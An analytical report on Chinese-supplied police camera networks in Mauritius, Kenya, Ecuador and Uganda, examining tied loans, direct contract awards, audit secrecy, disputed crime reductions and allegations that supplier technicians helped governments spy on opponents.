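Delivery in Mauritius was slow. The plan included 4,000 cameras at 2,000 sites, another 300 for traffic, and radios and smartphones for the police. The government opened the command centre in August 2019, two months after the whole system was due. According to L'Express' *Rapport de l'Audit- Safe City* (2021), by January 2021 the police had completed acceptance tests at 756 of the 2,000 sites, and only one of seven local command centres was in service. The auditor could not verify payments of 760 million rupees, which Kasenally puts at about $25 million, because the documents were missing. AidData reports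 that the serial numbers of some cameras did not match the specifications.

Huawei's more flattering account, *Safe Mauritius, the Inspiration for Heaven*, describes an "all-cloud" system that pools video, images and voice data from across the island, but it does not settle who controls the data. The government said the police did, but police officers testified in a court case that Mauritius Telecom held it. The telecom company replied that the data was at the Government Online Centre, a public body under the technology ministry.

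### How a tied loan works

The Institute of Development Studies gives a typical example, which appears in Semafor's *Africa's rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026). China Eximbank lends $250 million on condition that the buyer gets its cameras from Hikvision and a command centre from Huawei or ZTE. Such a deal usually goes through these steps:

1. The buyer and the supplier agree on a project and sign a commercial contract. In both Nigeria and Mauritius they did this about four months before the loan agreement.
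2. The buyer's government applies to the lender. It can also have a company borrow and guarantee the debt, as Mauritius did.
3. The lender assesses the project and signs a loan agreement that refers to the commercial contract.
4. The buyer pays the supplier a deposit from its own funds, often 15 percent.
5. As the work proceeds, the supplier sends invoices. Once the buyer approves them, the lender normally pays the supplier directly, so the money may never leave China.
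6. The borrower repays the lender.

The borrower cannot spend the loan on a rival's cameras or on another project, and it normally needs the lender's consent to replace the supplier. If the cameras are faulty, it usually still has to repay the bank. It has to pursue the supplier under a separate contract, and by then the supplier may already have received most of the payment.

### What cheap credit is worth to the supplier

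A low interest rate can make an expensive system the cheapest offer. Suppose a government buys a $100 million system and the lender finances the whole price at 2.5 percent, to be repaid in 15 equal yearly payments. Each payment is

100 × 0.025 ÷ (1 − 1.025⁻¹⁵) ≈ $8.08 million.

The government's other borrowing costs 8 percent. At that rate, a payment of $1.08 due next year is equivalent to $1 today, and later payments count for less still. The 15 payments are therefore worth

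8.08 × (1 − 1.08⁻¹⁵) ÷ 0.08 ≈ $69 million today.

A rival without a loan would have to charge $69 million to match this, so the supplier tied to the loan can charge about 45 percent more without costing the government more.

The calculation assumes that the two systems are equally good and cost the same to run, that both debts are in the same currency, that the loan has no fees and that the first payment is due after a year. Changing the financial terms changes the result considerably.

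| Terms | How much more the tied supplier can charge |
|---|---|
| As above | 45 percent |
| The loan covers only 85 percent of the price | 36 percent |
| The buyer's other borrowing costs 5 percent instead of 8 | 19 percent |
| The rival offers its own 15-year loan at 4 percent | 11 percent |
| Nigeria's terms: 85 percent financed, 20 years, 7 years' grace | 61 percent |

The last row uses Nigeria's actual loan terms but keeps the invented 8 percent interest rate for its other borrowing. On that assumption, ZTE's $470 million offer cost Nigeria about as much as a cash price of $293 million. Without competing bids, it is unclear whether ZTE overcharged or kept its price low and passed the whole benefit of the low-interest loan on to Nigeria.

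The fourth row shows how a rival can overcome most of its disadvantage by offering its own finance, such as American export credit. If a government cannot borrow elsewhere, the percentages mean little, because a supplier without finance is not a real alternative.

Nigeria found that a cheap loan for equipment is a poor bargain if the buyer cannot afford to keep the equipment working.

### What Chinese loan contracts require

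AidData has also studied 100 Chinese loan contracts. Nearly all contained strict confidentiality clauses, according to Devex's *How does China lend*. The exceptions were for borrowers whose laws required them to publish the contracts, which is how the researchers obtained them. A parliament that wants to read future loan agreements can therefore pass a disclosure law before the government borrows.

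Almost 30 percent of the contracts used collateral arrangements such as special bank accounts, according to CLBrief's *Chinese lenders imposing more stringent collateral requirements on low-income country borrowers*. Of those, 70 percent required the borrower to pay all the project's revenue into an account that protected the lender. One such loan requires Uganda to do this with the revenue of its only international airport.

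However, claims about collateral need checking. In 2018 the press reported that Kenya had pledged the port of Mombasa for a Chinese railway loan, but *How Africa Borrows From China* (Brautigam, Bhalaki and colleagues, 2022) argues that it had not. AidData's records list no collateral for the Nigerian or Mauritian loan. Police cameras earn little or no revenue that a lender could seize, and in Mauritius the bank had the state's guarantee instead.

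Most of the 100 contracts also let the lender cancel the loan and demand immediate repayment after a major change in law or policy in the borrower's country. In principle, such a clause could make a new government hesitate to shut down a camera network. Mauritius has kept its loan agreement secret, so outsiders cannot check whether it contains such a clause.

Brad Parks, AidData's director, told Devex that "Chinese lenders behave a lot like commercial lenders." Special accounts are very unusual in loans that a government guarantees in full, but fairly common when a commercial bank finances a toll road and expects to be repaid from the tolls. The World Bank publishes its loan agreements and generally opens the work it finances to companies from any country. The Nigerian and Mauritian loans were much cheaper than commercial credit, and AidData calculates that more than half the value of each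 amounted to a gift. A finance minister could reasonably accept some secrecy in return for that, though much of the harm from the secrecy falls on the minister's successors and the public.

### Which checks the loans removed

In both countries, the government had already chosen the supplier when it signed the loan, so holding a tender later could have meant losing the cheap credit. This gives officials a strong reason to resist competition once negotiations have begun. However, a tied loan does not itself cancel a tender, and Mauritius avoided one through an exemption in its own law.

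The loans weakened control over the budget more directly. A ministry that pays cash needs the full price at the start, and parliament can refuse it. Nigeria needed only 15 percent at first, and the main repayments began under a different president. In Mauritius, Mauritius Telecom owed the debt, so the police budget showed only the yearly lease payments. Parliament could vote on those payments but could not read the contracts behind them. Nigeria's legislature had an earlier say in the 2021 border project, where the House authorised the borrowing before the government signed the loan.

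The most serious obstacle an auditor met was in Mauritius, where the police gave the Director of Audit only extracts from the leases, although the constitution gives the Director access to all public accounts and related records. The police cited a non-disclosure clause in their agreement with Mauritius Telecom, so the secrecy came from a contract between two Mauritian organisations, not from the Chinese loan. The clause allowed disclosure if the other party agreed in writing.

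The auditor questioned whether the clause was constitutional. The prime minister replied in parliament that the auditor should have asked the Attorney General for advice. Lex objected that the law the prime minister cited concerns the meaning of legislation, not of contracts, and that a contract cannot override the constitution. Lex's argument is stronger, because if a contract could override the constitution, any ministry could avoid an audit by signing a confidentiality clause.

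Even so, the auditor's report disclosed the payment schedule, the delays and the missing documents. In Nigeria, AidData could trace the repayments because the national debt office publishes them. The public learned a good deal about the money from these checks, but only after the governments had committed themselves. The checks did much less to protect the people on camera. Mauritius has a data protection law that Kasenally considers among the best in Africa, but it lets the prime minister exempt personal data on security grounds. The safe city system's code of practice applies that exemption.

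Voters removed the Mauritian government in 2024, a few months before the first loan repayment fell due. The new government has kept the cameras and is finding more uses for them. Osman Mahomed, now the transport minister, chaired a meeting in July 2026 on using them to catch drivers who are speeding or using their phones, according to Le Mauricien's *Sur les routes*. The same month, allAfrica's *Ile Maurice* (2026) reported that Mauritius Telecom was drawing up specifications for a possible extension to pedestrian underpasses, which the original system was not designed to cover.

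A new dispute concerns the renewal of the contract for the system's central software and servers. In August 2026 Dev Sunassy, a member of the political group Linion Moris, asked the Financial Crimes Commission to investigate it, according to Le Mauricien's *FCC*. Citing a whistleblower, he alleged that the authorities chose the higher of two bids, which was about 700 million rupees more expensive. The higher bid may have been better, but if his account is right, investigators can this time compare the price with a rival bid.

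## Kenya: a police network built by the country's main telephone company

Kenya also bought its police cameras through a telephone company, and Huawei again supplied the equipment, but the credit came from the telephone company instead of a Chinese bank. In 2014 Safaricom, Kenya's largest mobile operator, offered to build a network for the police in Nairobi and Mombasa and to take no payment until a year after the system went into service.

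The plan included 1,800 cameras, 80 radio base stations, three control centres, 7,000 police handsets and desk sets, and internet connections for 195 police stations. Nation's *Sh14bn Safaricom deal to boost war on terror* said police would soon be able to pick a terror suspect out of a crowded street and track him from miles away. Much of the equipment, however, was meant to replace a radio system about 30 years old.

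### A direct award after two failures

The government had been trying to modernise police communications since 2002, according to the Kenya National Assembly's *Report of the Departmental Committee on Administration and National Security* (2014). In 2002 Tetra Radio won a licence for an emergency radio network but could not pay the $5.2 million fee, and the regulator cancelled the licence. In 2011 the High Court ordered the regulator to reserve for Tetra Radio a band of frequencies that the police were already using, and the regulator appealed. Safaricom planned to put the new police network on much of the same band, so Tetra Radio threatened to go back to court.

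The second attempt, in 2012, depended on Chinese government finance and was open only to Chinese firms. ZTE won, and Huawei, which had failed the technical evaluation, challenged the result. The government cancelled the tender after complaints that the price was inflated.

In March 2014 the interior ministry turned to Safaricom. Nation's *Why State House made a call to Safaricom chief over insecurity* reports that officials expected a direct award to be faster and felt safer with a company in which the state held 35 percent. On 24 March the police asked for permission to skip a tender. They received it the next day, and Safaricom had the award by 8 May.

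Kenyan law allowed a direct award for an urgent need if other methods were impractical and the ministry had neither foreseen the circumstances nor caused them by delay. The law also forbade using direct awards to avoid competition. The ministry cited terrorism, kidnapping and carjacking. But the police had wanted such a system since 2006, so the need was hardly unforeseen. The ministry also cited court challenges by rival bidders that had delayed earlier tenders.

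MPs on the security committee learned of the award from the press and in June told the ministry not to sign the contract. Business Daily's *Safaricom gets Sh7.5 billion payout for security network job* reports that they worried the 40 percent stake in Safaricom held by Britain's Vodafone could expose the police to spying. Business Daily's *Another House team questions Safaricom tender* reports that the energy and communications committee also objected that month, saying the contract did not meet the conditions for a direct award.

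Safaricom revealed at the hearings that it had chosen Huawei as a subcontractor, saying no other manufacturer could deliver within four months. The Standard's *Safaricom reveals Huawei involvement in CCTV tender* reported that evaluators had found Huawei unable to carry out a similar project two years earlier. In its findings, the security committee assessed Safaricom's competence but did not mention Huawei.

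The procurement regulator told the MPs that the award was lawful, and in July the security committee dropped its objections and recommended approval. It accepted that the need was urgent, partly because of the attacks at Mpeketoni, which happened a month after the award. It later replaced this approval with a demand that the contract comply with procurement law, according to Nation's *House amends report on Safaricom security deal*. The ministry already had to obey that law, so the demand added little. The first phase went live in May 2015.

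### The price and the mobile spectrum

The committee's report breaks down the price as follows.

| Item | Billion shillings |
|---|---|
| Building the network | 12.7 |
| Maintenance for five years | 2.2 |
| **Price before tax** | **14.9** |
| Value added tax and excise duty | 3.9 |
| **Price with tax** | **18.8** |
| Assumed value of mobile spectrum | −6.75 |
| **Cash due to Safaricom** | **12.0** |

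At the rate officials used, 90 shillings to the dollar, the price with tax was about $209 million. The 2026 study of 11 African countries gives a similar figure for Kenya, $219 million, which therefore probably includes tax that the Kenyan state paid to itself.

ZTE had offered to do the job for 17.7 billion shillings, according to ITWeb Africa's *True cost of Kenyan surveillance system revealed*. Safaricom's price was lower than ZTE's before tax and higher after it, so the comparison depends on whether ZTE's price included tax and whether the two offers covered the same work. Safaricom told MPs that it was charging at cost and would open its books and refund any overcharge.

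The cost of the credit is less clear. The minutes of Safaricom's hearing record an interest rate of 11.5 percent, but the Treasury planned four yearly payments of 3.007 billion shillings, which add up to the cash price with no interest added. At 11.5 percent, each payment would have been about 3.9 billion shillings. Either the price already included the interest or the Treasury left out about 3.6 billion shillings of interest.

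The deal included spectrum, the radio frequencies that mobile networks use. Safaricom needed more spectrum to offer 4G internet, and the 2014 plan deducted the spectrum's value from the bill. In September 2015 an official at the regulator confirmed that Safaricom had received a licence in the valuable 800 MHz band without competitive bidding. Alwala (2015), in *Safaricom allocated license for 800mhz*, wrote that the award "was tied to the security tender" and put the fee at $56.25 million.

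Airtel, a rival operator, objected to the exchange, and the regulator then divided the band equally among the three main operators. Safaricom paid $25 million for its 4G licence, according to Business Daily's *Safaricom pays Sh2.5bn fees for high-speed Internet band* (2017). The Treasury paid Safaricom 7.5 billion shillings in November 2016, and the company expected another 7.4 billion in quarterly instalments. These sums add up to the full price before tax, with no deduction for spectrum, so the two sides seem to have paid each other in cash instead of making the swap. Safaricom still gained a head start, because it could sell 4G across the country while its rivals were running trials.

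The government soon fell behind on its payments, paying 9.27 billion shillings in 2016 but only 881 million over the three years to June 2019, according to a press report carried by Money in Africa. Parliament's budget committee said Safaricom had signalled that it would disable the system over the unpaid bill, and the Treasury released 1.5 billion shillings. A later report on Money in Africa said the state still owed about 3.2 billion at the end of 2020.

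In 2014 Safaricom had assured MPs that the police alone would run the network and the company would have no access to it. But a supplier that can threaten to disable a system keeps some control over it, whether through the towers, the maintenance or the connections between sites. Unlike Nigeria, which owed its debt to a bank, Kenya owed the money to the company that kept its police network running.

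### Why the parts are hard to replace separately

The consultants who advised the committee called the communications network the core of the project, without which no other part could work. It was also the most expensive part. Bundling it with the cameras made technical sense, since cameras need connections and officers on the street need to hear from the control centre. It also put the network's supplier in a good position to supply everything else.

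| Part | What it depends on | What replacing it would require |
|---|---|---|
| Radio network | Towers, power, police frequencies | New base stations, and running both networks during the change |
| Handsets and vehicle sets | The radio network's standard and frequencies | New devices if either changes |
| Cameras | Fibre links and video software | New cameras, or software that can read the old ones |
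| Control centres | Camera feeds, maps, dispatch software | Moving the records and retraining staff |
| Storage | The video format | Copying recordings so that courts still accept them |
| Analytics | Clear images and reference photographs | New licences, and processing every watchlist photograph again |
| Maintenance | Spare parts, passwords, technical documents | A handover from the old supplier |

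The watchlist has to be processed again because one company's software generally can't use the numbers that another company's software produces from a face. In 2014 Kenya was still far from facing this problem. The committee noted that nobody had arranged to connect the cameras to the national registration bureau to help identify suspects.

The radio network uses LTE, the international standard behind 4G, which several manufacturers support, so another company could in principle supply new base stations or handsets. Replacing a few cameras is cheap if they use a common video standard. The hard parts of changing supplier are replacing the control software, transferring the stored records and keeping police radios working throughout. A contract can make this easier by requiring open interfaces, complete documentation and help with the handover.

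The consultants advised that the state did not need to own the towers as long as it owned the core systems and vetted the people who ran them. They also wanted an independent body, with members from each security agency, to manage the network. Safaricom instead kept a role. Its *FY20 Financial Statements* (2020) still list an annual management charge for the national secure network.

The government's stake in Safaricom, one of the original reasons for choosing the company, may also shrink. Mwanaspoti's *Treasury gives up Sh15bn in race for Safaricom dividends* describes a planned sale that would cut the state's share from 35 to 20 percent and give the South African company Vodacom control. The police could then depend on a company over which the government has much less influence.

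An earlier purchase shows that Kenya could change suppliers when little depended on the old one. In 2012 it hired a Chinese company, Nanjing Les Information Technology, to put cameras in central Nairobi for 464 million shillings. DFRLab's *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* reports the auditor-general's findings that senior staff sent to China for training spent the visit inspecting equipment, that the control room's manual was in Chinese, and that most of the cameras in the business district stopped working within months. A working system that thousands of officers use every day is much harder to abandon than one that has mostly failed.

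### Did the police network lead to Konza?

In April 2019 the Kenyan president's office announced a 17.5 billion shilling agreement with Huawei for a data centre and smart city systems, with low-cost Chinese finance. The data centre is at Konza, a new technology town south-east of Nairobi. The project may look like a continuation of the police network.

There is little evidence for that. A government data centre does not have to work with police radios, so Huawei could not claim that only its equipment would fit. Huawei had also worked for the government before the police project. DFRLab reports that Kenya had hired Huawei and ZTE to build its national fibre network, partly with finance from China Eximbank. If the money for Konza was available only with a Chinese contractor, this would explain the choice well enough. The police project probably helped Huawei's reputation among officials, but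 Huawei had lost the 2012 tender despite its earlier work in Kenya.

### Whether crime fell

Huawei claims that crime fell by 46 percent from 2014 to 2015 in the areas its system covered. CSIS compared this with police figures, which show a smaller fall in Nairobi and a slight rise in Mombasa. By 2017, reported crime in Nairobi was higher than before the installation.

The dates further weaken Huawei's claim. The first phase went live in May 2015 and Safaricom finished construction only in March 2016, so for much of the year in question the cameras were not in use or not yet installed. According to *A Technological Fix*, even Huawei's local executive, Adam Lane, said that crime also depends on lighting, drug use, unemployment and inequality, which the company's product cannot address.

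The police figures do not prove that the network failed, either. Crime might have risen further without it, and better communications can increase the number of crimes that people report and officers record. A sound evaluation would compare districts that received cameras with similar districts that did not. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that robberies fell by 12 percent in the districts with cameras and by 8 percent in the others. The cameras could account for about 4 percentage points of the fall, but only if robberies had been following the same trend in both groups beforehand.

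Such a study would also need victim surveys, to detect changes in how often crimes are reported, and figures for neighbouring districts, in case robbers moved there. Separating the effects of the cameras and the new radios would require giving some districts only one of them. Kenya could have done this by randomising the order of the planned extension to its other 45 counties. Terrorist attacks, the main justification for the purchase, are too rare for this method to detect a change, so an evaluator would have to examine individual investigations to see whether the video led police to anyone they would otherwise have missed.

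### Protesters and phone records

Wairagala Wakabi, a co-editor of the 2026 study, says in IPS's *AI* (2026) that Uganda and Zimbabwe have used AI surveillance to identify and monitor protesters. He does not name Kenya among these cases. The main accusations in Kenya concern Safaricom's ordinary phone network, which holds customers' location records, rather than the police cameras.

In November 2024 Senator Eddy Oketch asked whether Safaricom had an agreement to share subscribers' data with the government (Kinyanjui 2024, *Safaricom under fire as Senators demand answers on alleged data breaches*). Senators were looking into a series of abductions. The next month Douglas Kanja, the head of the police, said his service was not involved in abductions. Justin Muturi, a former attorney general, later accused Safaricom of helping to trace people who were then abducted. According to the Business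 & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya*, Safaricom denied any contact with security agencies over the arrest of Albert Ojwang, who later died.

A court acquitted a student accused of sharing a false image about President William Ruto, and found that investigators had searched his devices unlawfully. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that his lawyer also alleges Safaricom gave the police his location without a court order, but the ruling on the devices does not prove that.

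Huawei's position is that the police would be responsible for any misuse of the cameras. Lane told a journalist that the company installs and maintains the technology, while the police operate it under their own policies and national law. DFRLab's paper calls this framing reductive because it ignores the consequences of selling such a system where the law is weak.

### What the 2019 law changed

Kenya had no general data protection law when Safaricom built the network. The committee's consultants warned that the country also lacked rules for using the footage as evidence, and they described the intrusion on privacy as "a necessary evil in this age of terrorism".

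The Data Protection Act of November 2019 covers public bodies as well as companies. It requires a lawful reason for handling personal data and a risk assessment before any high-risk use. People can ask what data an organisation holds about them, and can complain to a data commissioner. The Act exempts processing necessary for national security or the public interest. The police could cite this exemption for most of what the cameras do, but they would still have to process data lawfully, collect no more than necessary, keep it accurate and protect it.

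The Act can apply to systems that predate it. In 2021 the High Court held that the government should have assessed the risks of its digital identity scheme, even though the scheme had begun before the Act took effect. The same reasoning could apply to the police network, particularly if the police add cameras or software to it.

However, a legal duty does not by itself change how a control room works. Wakabi concluded in 2026 that none of the 11 countries, including Kenya, had a legal framework that could balance security against rights. Jili adds that it is unclear where the Kenyan state gets the images for face recognition or how it uses them, and a resident who does not know that the police hold her photograph has little reason to ask for it.

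## Ecuador and Uganda: training and technical help supplied with surveillance systems

A police force that buys a camera network usually needs help to run it. The supplier's engineers install and repair the software, and the supplier or its government may train the operators. Critics of Chinese suppliers suspect that buyers also learn methods of political control from this help. The governments of Ecuador and Uganda both bought equipment from Huawei and faced accusations of spying on opponents.

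### How Ecuador came to buy ECU 911

ECU 911 is Ecuador's national emergency service. People call a single number, and dispatchers from several agencies work in shared control rooms, where they also watch street cameras.

Ecuador's government itself sought out the system. Quito and Guayaquil had started small camera schemes in 2002, and a delegation later went to Beijing to inspect the surveillance for the 2008 Olympic Games. In 2011 President Rafael Correa asked Chinese military attachés for help and bypassed public bidding, according to *The Global Expansion of PRC Surveillance Technology* (Weber, 2024), a report for the International Republican Institute, an American organisation that promotes democracy abroad.

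The main contractor was CEIEC, part of a Chinese state-owned defence group. It started work in May 2011, according to *ECU911 System in Ecuador*, a page on the Chinese government's Belt and Road Portal. The command centre in Quito opened in December 2012. Huawei supplied many of the cameras.

AidData's *CDB provides $240 million loan to set up security service ECU 911* dates the loan to 2012 and names the China Development Bank, a state-owned bank, as the lender. AidData thinks the money probably came from a $2 billion loan the bank made to Ecuador in 2011, and it applies that loan's terms: a fixed interest rate of 7.159 percent, a two-year grace period and an eight-year maturity. At that rate, first-year interest on $240 million would be about $17 million, compared with $6 million at Nigeria's rate of 2.5 percent.

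A low interest rate therefore cannot explain Ecuador's choice. Autonomía Digital's *The Impact of China's Digital Security Model in Ecuador* (2026) offers a better explanation: Ecuador had defaulted on its debts in 2008 and could no longer borrow from its usual lenders.

The bank also required security for the whole 2011 loan, of which the cameras were a small part. Ecuador's state oil company had to sell at least 72,000 barrels a day to PetroChina, which paid into an account at the bank. The account always had to hold at least 130 percent of the loan payment due in the current quarter.

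By about 2018 the system had 16 regional centres and about 4,300 cameras, according to AidData. The Belt and Road Portal also counts 16 centres.

In addition to the loan, China donated equipment and a laboratory to Ecuador. AidData's *Project ID* entry on one donation lists about 450 cameras, 1,640 video and storage systems and 14 servers, all made by Huawei and CEIEC and delivered in 2017. The agreement also included training for Ecuadorian technicians. AidData reports that in 2016 China paid $10 million for a laboratory at the ECU 911 headquarters, which President Xi Jinping came to open. The donations saved Ecuador money but gave it more equipment that only the original suppliers could easily maintain.

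### Police courses and the intelligence service

Ecuadorian police officers were studying in China before ECU 911 existed. Weber reports that in 2009 Ecuador sent officers to Beijing Foreign Studies University for a year-long programme in Chinese, which covered drug trafficking, smuggling, terrorism and telephone fraud. Middle-ranking and senior officers also took an advanced course at Zhejiang Police College. The course included visits to local police stations and the headquarters of Hikvision, the camera manufacturer.

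Autonomía Digital goes further, saying that hundreds of Ecuadorian officials trained in China between 2011 and 2025 and that the courses promoted a model of security based on social stability, centralised data and control of the digital space. It gives few references for this, and the courses Weber lists sound like ordinary police subjects.

The evidence that Ecuador used the cameras politically is stronger. *Hecho en China y exportado a Ecuador* (SilvanoHdz, 2019) summarises a New York Times investigation which found that the video also went to the national intelligence agency, Senain. A former head of the agency told the newspaper that Correa's government had used the technology to control opponents. The New York Times' *In a Secret Bunker in the Andes* describes the reporters' visit to an unmarked Senain bunker.

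In April 2019 Correa's successor, Lenín Moreno, said that the previous government had "perversely" used ECU 911 for espionage, according to Global Voices' *We are living under constant video surveillance in Ecuador* (2022). Moreno had fallen out with Correa and had a political reason to accuse him, but the former intelligence chief's account supports the accusation. Moreno also said that such practices had stopped, but Weber cites reports that ECU 911 kept sharing video with the intelligence service while Moreno's government investigated.

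Mario Pazmiño, a retired colonel and critic of Correa, was one of the people under surveillance. He says that secret police used to follow him, and that a camera outside his home then replaced them. If he is right, the government was already watching its critics and the cameras made this cheaper. Weber's report on Ecuador, Kyrgyzstan and Malaysia is highly critical of China, but it similarly concludes that Beijing did not push these countries to misuse the technology.

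Accounts conflict on whether ECU 911 used face recognition. In 2016 the service's deputy director for technology confirmed to a digital rights group that it was in use. Ecuador had earlier bought Russian software for recognising faces and voices. A 2019 summary by SilvanoHdz says the cameras would have face recognition soon. Autonomía Digital reports that officials denied using it, but that technical reports found the equipment could support it.

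### ECU 911 today

The system has always been used for emergency response as well as control. The European Emergency Number Association certified it in 2016, and the Belt and Road Portal reports that it sends help within three minutes in more than 87 percent of cases. Its effect on crime is much less certain. Officials credited it with the fall in murders up to 2017, but police reforms and social programmes took place in the same years, and a severe wave of violence followed a few years later.

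Maintenance then became a problem. Autonomía Digital reports that the network had more than 6,600 working cameras in 2021, but over 17 percent of its cameras broke down from 2022 onwards and the servers neared their storage limits. American sanctions on CEIEC complicated repairs, while the company raised its maintenance prices and provided less support. Because the software is closed, another company cannot easily take over maintenance.

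The network has nonetheless kept running. On election day, 29 November 2026, it had 16 regional centres, 14 smaller operations rooms and more than 6,000 active cameras, 1,285 of which covered the areas around polling places (Clavijo, 2026, *Más de 6 000 cámaras del ECU 911 vigilan la jornada electoral*).

ECU 911 can also draw on about 21,000 municipal cameras that 50 local governments have linked to it, according to Merizalde (2026), in *Alrededor de 21 mil cámaras de municipios están interconectadas al ECU 911*. National and local politicians now argue over who may view them. In July the service's director, Juan Carlos Paladines, told legislators that it views municipal cameras only on demand. He also cited an intelligence report of an alleged "mirror room" in Guayaquil's city government, according to Romero Páez (2026), in *Cámaras de Segura EP*. Teleamazonas' *Pabel Muñoz* (2026) reports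 that the national government took control of Quito's municipal cameras in August, and that the mayor denied the city had misused them.

In June 2025 Ecuador's National Assembly passed an intelligence law that critics fear will allow access to data without a court order (Morales, 2025, *Asamblea Nacional aprueba Ley de Inteligencia con 77 votos*). By contrast, a 2026 resolution on data protection requires impact assessments, strict limits on how long agencies keep data, and human oversight of decisions based on algorithms.

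A bill to regulate video surveillance is also before the Assembly. At a hearing on the bill in June, Paladines asked for access to the cameras of public and private institutions in specific cases, according to the Asamblea Nacional del Ecuador's *ECU 911 plantea integrar cámaras públicas y privadas para fortalecer la seguridad*. The committee was still hearing experts on the bill later in the year.

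### Whether Bolivia and Venezuela copied it

Bolivia, Venezuela and Angola bought similar systems. TechNode's *China faces criticism for surveillance systems sold to Ecuador* (2019), drawing on the New York Times investigation, calls them replicas. Venezuela's plan was far larger, with a target of 30,000 additional cameras.

*Chinese technology improves Ecuador's emergency reaction capability*, an article favourable to CEIEC, presents the Bolivian and Venezuelan contracts as a result of Ecuador's success. Ecuador's system may well have helped CEIEC sell to the other two countries. But CEIEC supplied all three, and SilvanoHdz describes the Bolivian and Venezuelan deals as similar to Ecuador's, so the systems could look alike even if neither government had studied how Ecuador used its own. To show that Bolivia and Venezuela also copied Ecuador's use of the system, researchers would need evidence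 that they sent the video to their intelligence services in the way Ecuador did.

### Uganda: a public price and a secret contract

After a series of murders by gunmen on motorcycles, Ugandan President Yoweri Museveni introduced a security plan in 2018, and his government asked parliament for permission to borrow money for a camera network. Parliament of Uganda's *Gov't to borrow US$104 million for cameras* (2018) puts the cost at $126.2 million, of which $104 million would come from Standard Chartered, a British bank. Huawei was already the designated contractor and, unlike the suppliers in Nigeria and Mauritius, won the contract without a loan from a Chinese state bank.

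The police had already installed 1,726 of 3,233 planned cameras when parliament approved the loan, and 1,310 of those worked, according to the Parliament of Uganda's *Parliament passes loan for CCTV network expansion*. One opposition member, Allan Ssewanyana, asked why the country should spend 12 years repaying a loan for cameras that might not work.

The loan request made the price public, but the contract terms remain secret, according to the Ugandan group Unwanted Witness in Privacy International's *Huawei infiltration in Uganda*. The group writes that it is also unclear whether the government chose Huawei lawfully or how much data the company will keep. The first phase gave Kampala 83 monitoring centres with 522 operators and 50 commanders. The police planned to connect the system to data held by the tax, identity and immigration authorities. A link to the identity register could be especially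 powerful if it gave the police photographs of people who had never been suspects.

Police told Reuters in 2019 that the cameras would sharply reduce violent crime. Ingrid Turinawe, an opposition leader, called the project "just a tool to track us, hunt us and persecute us".

Katumba Wamala, a minister who survived an assassination attempt in 2021, told a parliamentary committee in October 2026 that video from the cameras had helped identify the suspects now on trial (Kimathi, 2026, *Ministers Katumba, Otafiire applaud Police CCTVs in crime fight*). Another minister, Kahinda Otafiire, said that the Huawei cameras worked, apart from some with technical faults.

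The committee was investigating a different supplier, a Russian company that provides digital number plates for tracking vehicles. The project's cost has risen from $123 million to $257 million, according to allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026), and Museveni has summoned the company's owners to explain. Uganda's government evidently relies on more than one country for surveillance.

### The accusation against Huawei's technicians

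In August 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei technicians had personally helped African governments spy on political opponents in at least two cases. Nexa's *Huawei Technicians Helped African Governments Spy on Political Opponents* (2019) reproduces a passage saying that the technicians intercepted encrypted messages and social media and used mobile phone data to track people. The newspaper's sources were senior security officials who worked directly with the technicians.

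In Uganda, Huawei employees reportedly helped a police or intelligence cyber unit get into the WhatsApp group of Bobi Wine, a musician and opposition politician. The authorities then arrested him and dozens of his supporters. According to The Chronicle's *Huawei technicians help governments in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents*, the spyware used in Uganda came from an Israeli company. In Zambia, Huawei technicians reportedly helped the government get into the phones and Facebook pages of its critics.

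Huawei completely rejected allegations that its employees had helped the governments of Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, saying it had "never been engaged in 'hacking' activities". Its lawyer wrote a complaint to the newspaper that reported them, and both governments denied the allegations, according to South China Morning Post's *Huawei denies helping governments of Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents*.

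The Zambian denial is hard to reconcile with a Facebook post from April 2019. Zambia's ruling party said in the post that police working with "Chinese experts at Huawei have managed to track" four anti-government bloggers, whom the police arrested. The China Project's *Huawei helps African governments spy on opponents* (2019) cites the post as public evidence. The party may have been boasting, and tracking someone does not necessarily involve hacking, but the party voluntarily named Huawei months before the newspaper did.

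The Ugandan case depends much more on unnamed officials. Later accounts by Privacy International and Weber repeat the newspaper's findings without adding witnesses or documents. The allegation is credible because the sources described work they had taken part in, but it remains unproven. The newspaper found no evidence of spying in Africa on Beijing's behalf. The alleged hacking did not involve the street cameras, so it is better evidence of what officials can ask of a supplier's staff than of how the camera contract worked.

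### How practice could spread

A supplier's country could influence how the police use a system through training courses, engineers who stay to run it, and the software's default settings. Teaching people to operate what they bought does not by itself count as influence in any of these cases.

A course that teaches an officer to search video by number plate gives him a skill. It has also changed his norms if he comes home and treats protest organisers as suspects when he did not before. Researchers could look for this change in search logs. In an invented example, 3 in every 1,000 searches in a control room concern political activists. If the figure later rises to 8 among officers who took a course and stays at 3 among their colleagues, the course is a likely cause, provided that the police did not choose those officers for political work. Changes in written rules after senior officials return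 from China would also be evidence of the courses' influence, especially if the wording followed Chinese rules.

The published evidence falls well short of proving this. SilvanoHdz repeats a count of 36 countries whose officials have received Chinese training in how to "guide public opinion", so some Chinese courses do teach political control. But attendance does not prove that officials applied what they were taught, and Ecuador's intelligence service would probably have taken an interest in Correa's opponents without foreign training.

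Engineers who stay have passwords, technical knowledge and regular contact with officials, who may ask them for favours. According to Weber, Ecuador's security minister thanked CEIEC after the 2016 earthquake for its work on ECU 911, which he said played a major role in the rescue. Nothing suggests that the company's engineers took part in spying.

Work orders, access logs or messages could show whether engineers proposed a political use or only carried it out. The allegations from Uganda and Zambia come closest to such evidence. Even if they are true, the Ugandan authorities asked for the help, according to Weber. The technicians would then have helped a government do something it already wanted to do, which is still serious, but they would not have proposed it.

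**Default settings.** Some settings follow from the equipment itself. A camera that records at 2 megabits per second, an assumed but realistic rate, produces about 21.6 gigabytes a day. For 4,300 cameras, that makes 93 terabytes a day:

| Video kept for | Storage needed |
|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.65 petabytes |
| 30 days | 2.8 petabytes |
| 90 days | 8.4 petabytes |

When the disks fill up, the software typically records over the oldest video, even if the law requires the police to keep it longer. Whoever decides how much storage to install therefore limits how long the police can keep video, perhaps years before a legislature considers the matter.

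Watchlists involve similar choices, such as who may add a name and whether entries ever expire. In Myanmar's capital, a system with Huawei cameras alerts the authorities when it recognises a wanted person. Huawei says it did not supply the recognition software, according to Privacy International's *Mapping Huawei's Smart Cities creep*. Huawei may therefore not have chosen the settings.

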